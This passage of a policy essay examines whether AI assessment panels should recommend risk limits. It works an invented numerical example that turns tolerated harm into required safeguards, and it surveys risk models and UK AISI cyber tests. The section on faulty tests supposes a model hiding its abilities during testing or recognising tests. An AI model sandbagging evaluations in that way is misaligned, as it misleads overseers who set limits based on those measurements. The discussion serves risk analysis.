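Before Zhang's experiment, participants guessed how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. Van Sebille and colleagues describe a similar result in an older study, where a persuasive tone reduced trust because it did not match what people expected of the scientist. The drop disappeared when the scientist was open about the aim.

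A panel that has promised for years not to prescribe policy would therefore lose more trust by making a recommendation than one that governments had set up to make them. Nobody is surprised when the ICRP recommends a dose limit. If governments want limits from the UN panel, it should lose less trust if they publicly change its mandate first than if recommendations gradually appear in its reports.

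However, *Values in environmental research*, which reports two experiments from 2017, found that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose some credibility. The effect seemed to depend on whether readers shared those values, whether the conclusion suited them, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. This complicates the proposal by Edenhofer and others that panels state the values behind their scenarios. Disclosing a value judgment is still better than hiding it, even if the panel loses a little credibility.

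### From one scientist to a mandated body

None of these experiments tested advocacy by an AI expert or an official panel. Eos pointed out in 2016 that people might have reacted differently to Kotcher's posts if they had come from an institution. Zhang did test an institution, but *Nature* endorsed a candidate without being asked, whereas a panel with a mandate to recommend limits would be doing its job. A risk limit is also a policy, and Zhang distinguishes policy advocacy like Dr Wilson's from political endorsements.

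Public surveys measure what a thousand or more strangers think after a few minutes of reading, whereas a panel depends on the trust of about two hundred governments, whose officials read its reports for years and have interests to defend. A panel also depends on other scientists. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, identifies the worry that colleagues will doubt an advocate's ability to be objective. Public surveys cannot address this worry, and a panel would suffer if its best potential authors stayed away because of it, even if the public never noticed.

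Researchers could run a more relevant experiment without much difficulty. They could give officials from several countries the same summary of evidence on AI and biological weapons, include a recommended threshold in half the copies, and ask how much the officials trust the evidence. Until someone does this, the claim that recommending limits would destroy a panel's credibility is a plausible guess, and it may well be right about governments that dislike the limit.

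### One person, two roles

Bengio's defenders usually argue that he speaks for the panel when it reports and for himself when he signs a letter. The International AI Safety Report makes this separation explicit by stating that neither it nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy. A ban on outside advocacy would also silence some of the people who know most about the subject, or drive them off the panels. Many members of the public seem to want scientists to speak out. In a 2021 survey of about 900 people in Germany and the United States, which one of the researchers describes in Scientific American, most respondents thought climate scientists should be politically engaged.

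The press sometimes keeps scientists' personal advocacy separate from their panel roles. Reporting on the October letter, Reuters and Nichols introduced Bengio as an AI pioneer and Turing Award winner, not as co-chair of the UN panel. The campaigners have been less careful. The Global Call lists Bengio as chair of the international report on AI safety and Mindermann as its scientific lead, and mentions Jouzel's and Valentini's links to the IPCC and its Nobel Peace Prize. None of those bodies supported the call, but a reader could easily think they had.

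The UN has blurred the two roles. On a page introducing the panel, it quotes Ressa, as co-chair, saying that the risks on the current path are "too high". That is a judgment about acceptable risk, which the panel itself has never made.

A sceptical government can understand all of this and still discount the panel's work, reasoning that people who want red lines are likely to find evidence for them. The same suspicion would make a reassuring finding from a panel under Bengio unusually convincing. But it makes alarming findings less credible, and a disclaimer does little to change that.

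It would help if chairs stopped signing statements about limits during their terms, while ordinary members stayed free to sign. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee similarly suggested that the panel's leaders keep out of climate negotiations. Without Bengio's signature, the October letter would still have had about 399 signatories, though it might have had fewer headlines, since both articles put his name near the top. His opinions have been public since at least 2024, so abstaining now would not make him look neutral. But his term on the UN panel runs until February 2029, and governments may well ask the panel about limits before then.

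## Mapping conditional limits for AI: a worked example

A carbon budget table lists several limits on warming and how much CO2 each one allows. No panel has published anything similar for AI, but most of the parts exist. Researchers have described how to turn a tolerance for harm into a limit on what a model can do. The OECD has set out how far AI might advance by 2030, and a few groups have built numerical models of the risks. A worked example with invented numbers shows how the parts would fit together and where they would fail.

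### From tolerated harm to a limit on ability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold states how much harm is too much and how probable it may be. For example, an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than so many percentage points. They proposed deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in three steps:

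1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the routes from an AI model's abilities to harm.
3. Use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards.

The detour is worthwhile because tests measure abilities rather than the harm people care about. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, so they wanted risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to define a risk threshold. That would suit an assessment panel, since governments would decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the technical work to the panel.

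Governments have been slow to do their part. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

### The map

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people around the world make 20 serious attempts a year to cause a biological catastrophe, and that without AI each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. That comes to one catastrophe a century. AI multiplies the chance of success, and safeguards block some of its help. Then:

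added catastrophes per year = n × q × (u − 1) × (1 − e)

- n is the number of attempts a year, here 20
- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, here 0.0005
- u is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance
- e is the share of AI's help that safeguards block

Subtracting 1 from u leaves out the catastrophes that would have happened anyway. If AI makes success five times as probable and there are no safeguards, the formula gives 0.04 added catastrophes a year, or one every 25 years. A government that tolerates 0.02 a year needs safeguards that block half of the help. In general:

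required e = 1 − tolerance ÷ (n × q × (u − 1))

A negative result means that the government needs no safeguards to stay within its tolerance.

| Tolerated added risk | AI doubles success (u = 2) | u = 5 | u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year (one catastrophe in 50 years) | 0% | 50% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 a year (one in 1,000 years) | 90% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

A government chooses the row. The columns describe a fact about AI models that testers have to establish, whereas the columns of the carbon budget table give the odds of success, which a government also chooses.

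The same formula produces capability thresholds. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so e is effectively zero. The added risk then stays within 0.02 a year if u is at most 3, and within 0.001 if u is at most 1.1. If safeguards reliably block 90% of the help, the limits on u rise to 21 and 2. A government could write any of these four limits into a rule, although no realistic trial could distinguish a u of 1.1 from no help.

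Both rows are lenient by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in 100 billion to one in a million. At one in a million, even a model that doubled the chance of success would need safeguards that blocked 99.99% of its help. Those limits cover activities such as transporting dangerous substances, and a society might accept more risk from a technology with larger benefits. But judging by the survey, governments' tolerances differ by far more than the factor of 20 in the table.

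A proper map would also show the side effects of each goal, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted. Suppose 100,000 biologists use the model and a strict filter wrongly refuses 1% of them. The developer then turns away 1,000 biologists to hinder 20 attackers. A government might or might not accept that tradeoff, but it should know the numbers before it picks a row.

The value of e also has to cover every model an attacker could use. If one company blocks 99% of dangerous help and a rival with an equally capable model blocks none, attackers will use the rival's model, and the first company's safeguards will make almost no difference.

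### Scenarios as columns

Nobody knows which column will apply in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four OECD scenarios that the International AI Safety Report used, and it does not assign them probabilities either. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress.

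A conditional map can use such scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Suppose experts expected u to be about 2 if progress stalled, 5 if it slowed and 20 if it continued. A government with the laxer tolerance would learn that it needs no safeguards if progress stalls and nearly 90% effective ones if it continues. It could then fund research on strong safeguards now and wait to see whether it has to require them.

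The OECD paper also includes variations on its scenarios, some of which matter for limits. In one, AI remains largely confined to digital work, and in another it stays poor at learning and remembering. A model confined to digital work might help a great deal with planning an attack but very little in a laboratory. Two futures with similar overall progress could therefore belong in different columns.

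A panel would also need to replace the lowest scenario, since AI has already passed it.

### When the starting risk is unknown

The chance of success without AI, q, is the hardest number to estimate because successful attacks are so rare. Suppose experts think 0.05% is the best estimate but that the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. For a model with a u of 5, the required safeguards become:

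| Chance of success without AI | Required e, tolerance 0.02 | Required e, tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 99.75% |

For the government with the looser tolerance, the evidence is compatible with anything from doing nothing to blocking 95% of the help. That range is slightly wider than the one in the first table, where u ran from 2 to 20. Even perfect tests of AI models would not narrow it, because q describes what attackers can do without AI.

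The government with the stricter tolerance is better off because it can begin building safeguards before the experts agree. It needs to block at least three-quarters of the dangerous help whichever estimate is right. But the two ends of its range are further apart than they look, since safeguards may let through 25% of that help at one end and only 0.25% at the other. Meeting a limit a hundred times stricter is probably a completely different engineering problem.

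Printing only the middle row would mislead readers, much as the 59 cm figure for sea-level rise did, because the highest estimate contributes most of the expected harm. If the three values of q are equally probable, their average is 0.185%, nearly four times the best estimate. A government that wants to keep the average added risk at 0.02 a year would then have to block about 86% of the help, rather than the 50% implied by the best estimate.

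History helps only a little in estimating q. With 20 attempts a year, the chance that none would have succeeded in the past 20 years is about 98% for the lowest value of q, 82% for the middle one and 13% for the highest. Twenty years without a success would therefore be decent evidence against the highest value, but would hardly distinguish the other two.

The map can still help a government decide what to research. Here, a better estimate of how often attackers fail without AI, and why, would be more useful than another test of the latest model. Officials could not learn this from a report that merely described the risk as uncertain.

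### What real risk models have found

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a fuller version of this calculation at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They describe who might attack whom and how, then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of each step and the damage. They first estimate what each of these would be without AI. Then they show experts a task from a standard AI test and ask how the estimates would change if that were the hardest task a model could do. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

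This method yields conditional statements. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the researchers can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. To check the review process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single expert in a field with plenty of data.

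A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of them. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and the researchers used AI models as stand-in experts to produce estimates at scale. The models' estimates of the total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates.

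The human experts disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which governments most want to limit. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree, and a panel could publish a map for the same reason.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real version of the map in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success, then scale the result according to who can use the model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Keeping the addition below $1 billion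 would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create, so e in the invented example would have to be 98.5%. For a limit of $500 million, e would have to be about 99.3%.

The $500 billion estimate has a tenfold range, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other figures scale with it, so the e required for the $1 billion limit ranges from about 93% to 99%. Anterola and colleagues set most of the remaining inputs themselves and present them as illustrations. They also count no benefit from defenders' use of AI, although they think defensive AI is most advanced against phishing and other common crimes, which account for almost three-quarters of the added harm. Without those crimes, the added harm would still be about $18 billion.

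They draw a strong conclusion only about public access, which exceeds $1 billion throughout the tenfold range. Whether access for vetted customers is acceptable depends on how well the vetting works, and they have no measurements of that. A panel with thin evidence can therefore answer one question a government might ask but not the next, so it should mark which entries in its map hold across the whole range.

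For biological attacks, they decline to give a number because the evidence is too thin, but they explain what is missing. An attack must succeed at several stages, from planning to release, and its overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. If attackers already have a 50% chance of planning correctly, perfect help with planning can at most double their overall chance. For u to reach 20, AI would have to help with the physical and practical stages too, and researchers have few agreed tests for those. The product can also understate the danger, because attackers who fail to obtain something one way may find another.

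For now, the map's biological section should probably either omit numbers or label them as expert guesses. Experts could supply these guesses through the structured method used for the ice sheets. The panel could also ask several teams to build risk models and show the results side by side, as the IPCC does with its scenarios. The teams would need to work independently. Anterola and colleagues took their method and some of their probabilities from SaferAI's work, so agreement between the two would prove little.

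### AI has no equivalent of a degree

Every government measures warming in degrees, and a tonne of CO2 has about the same effect whoever emits it. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers, by contrast, compare new models with a variety of baselines, so they measure u from different starting points. For instance, OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. The same model could have a large u against one baseline and a small u against the other.

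One candidate for a common scale is the OECD's, which scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation, with human abilities as the reference. According to the OECD, such a scale stays informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. But it measures general ability, so two models with the same score for problem solving could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, because one has learned more virology or refuses fewer requests.

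A narrower scale might work better. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber tripwire based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed all 32 steps at least some of the time. In April 2026, both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have triggered it. At the time, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted Mythos Preview, the more capable model.

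The result of such a test depends on the token budget and the number of attempts. Models get up to 59% further with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, so the proposal fixes the budget at 100 million. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100, so the proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. It also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval it specifies, a single success meets that requirement.

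Some dangers do not fit the formula. Without AI, the chance of AI escaping human control is zero, so u has nothing to multiply, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues replace expected harm with a test of whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of progress. A panel would probably need a separate map for each danger, and governments could not simply add the maps together.

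### If the tests are wrong

If a model hides its abilities during testing, governments would use the wrong column. Suppose testers measure a u of 5 and a government requires safeguards that block 50% of the help. If the real u is 20, the added risk is 0.095 catastrophes a year, almost five times the government's tolerance. The added risk can also exceed the tolerance when u is measured correctly but safeguards work less well in use than in the laboratory. If u is 20 and safeguards block 80% of dangerous requests instead of the 89.5% they blocked in the laboratory, the added risk is nearly double the tolerance.

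A map can allow for this with another condition. If testers think a model's real u could be four times the measured one, a government can use the column for 20 when the test result is 5. This would require stricter safeguards, and the map would show how much stricter. Someone still has to judge how far off the tests might be, which is difficult when a model can recognise a test. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves.

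### What the map leaves out

The invented table offers two tolerances, and a reader who knows nothing else may assume a sensible government would choose something between them. If the table had instead offered one in a million and one in a billion, a tolerance of 0.001 would look reckless. Beck and Mahony's history of carbon removal suggests that this kind of influence can last for years.

The table also presents safeguards on AI models as the only remedy. But the added risk depends on n, q and e in the same way, so halving the chance of success without AI reduces it as much as blocking half of AI's help. For a model with a u of 5, a government with the laxer tolerance could meet that tolerance by making dangerous materials harder to buy, without changing the model. That would also prevent some attacks that do not involve AI. If only machine-learning experts drew up the map, they might well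 overlook this option.

The example also leaves out vaccines and treatments that AI helps to develop, which makes limits look more attractive. Holding n at 20 makes them look less attractive, because AI might lead more people to try. If AI doubled the number of attempts as well as making each five times as likely to succeed, the added risk without safeguards would be 0.09 a year instead of 0.04, and meeting the laxer tolerance would require safeguards that block 78% of the help.

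Letting outsiders add rows and columns would help more than giving a range for every number, because a range covers only the quantities that somebody thought to include. With a spreadsheet that contains the formula, a government could within a minute try its own tolerance or its own estimate of the number of attackers. The panel's starting values would still influence readers, but readers could see and change them.

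### From April to December 2026

The maps may also go out of date before anyone uses them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

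AISI then built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

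*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Progress had outpaced AISI's forecasts before. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed that trend too. The earlier estimate implies that task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and the later one implies almost sixfold growth.

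A panel that published an annual map in April 2026 would have placed the best models in roughly the right column for cyberattacks, but by December those models would have been well outside it. The map itself stays accurate for longer than the models' position on it, because the safeguards required for a u of 20 are the same whether models reach 20 next month or in five years. A panel can therefore prepare by adding columns for abilities that no model has yet. In the invented example, a u of 100 requires safeguards that block 98% of the help for the laxer tolerance and 99.9% for the stricter one.

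### Updates between reports

The models' position needs frequent updates, which can be short. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which combine experts' earlier estimates with new results. Suppose a panel gives a new model a 50% chance of having a u of 2, a 40% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 20. The average u is then 5, so the laxer tolerance requires safeguards that block 50% of the help.

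The model then passes a hard test. The panel thinks a model with a u of 2 would pass it 10% of the time, one with a u of 5 30% of the time, and one with a u of 20 90% of the time. Multiplying each earlier probability by the matching pass rate, and rescaling the results to total 100%, gives about 19%, 46% and 35%. The average u rises to 9.6, and the required safeguards to 77%. A panel could publish this update the same week, on one page, without reopening the rest of the report.

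The arithmetic is easy, but the panel has to agree in advance what each test result would mean, and it has to get results from developers or testing bodies within days. Test results are more useful for this than trials with human volunteers, which Murray and colleagues describe as expensive and quickly obsolete. The International AI Safety Report's updates and the UN panel's briefs would be suitable places to publish such numbers, but none has contained any so far.

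### Who asks for the map

Governments could reduce the panel's influence over the options by choosing the rows themselves, as they did when they asked the IPCC about 1.5 °C. For AI, a government might ask what it would take to keep the added biological risk below one catastrophe in 1,000 years if models multiplied success by 20. In the invented example, the panel would answer that safeguards must block 99.5% of the help models give, then explain what that would cost and whether anyone had shown it was possible. Anterola and colleagues stress that their 98.5% target for cyberattacks is not evidence that any existing safeguards meet it.

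Several governments could each state how much risk they would tolerate, and the panel could include every answer in its table. A country with weak hospitals might want a stricter limit than one with a large biotechnology industry, and they wouldn't have to settle that difference before the panel began its work. The governments would still have to agree on a common limit eventually, because pathogens cross borders, but by then they could compare the drawbacks of the alternatives.

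There is some demand for this kind of work. Officials from nine countries, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, contributed to the OECD scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers policymakers five futures, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Both sets of scenarios describe what AI might do, but the officials who worked on them did not have to say how much harm they would accept.

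That may be the largest obstacle. A minister can support a limit of 1.5 °C without mentioning deaths, but few would want to announce that one extra catastrophe every 50 years is acceptable. A panel could begin with figures that are already in law. Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident and they applied it to a year's total. For biological attacks, they suggest using the same law's figure of more than 50 deaths. These figures define the size of a catastrophe, but a government would still have to decide how often it is willing to risk one.
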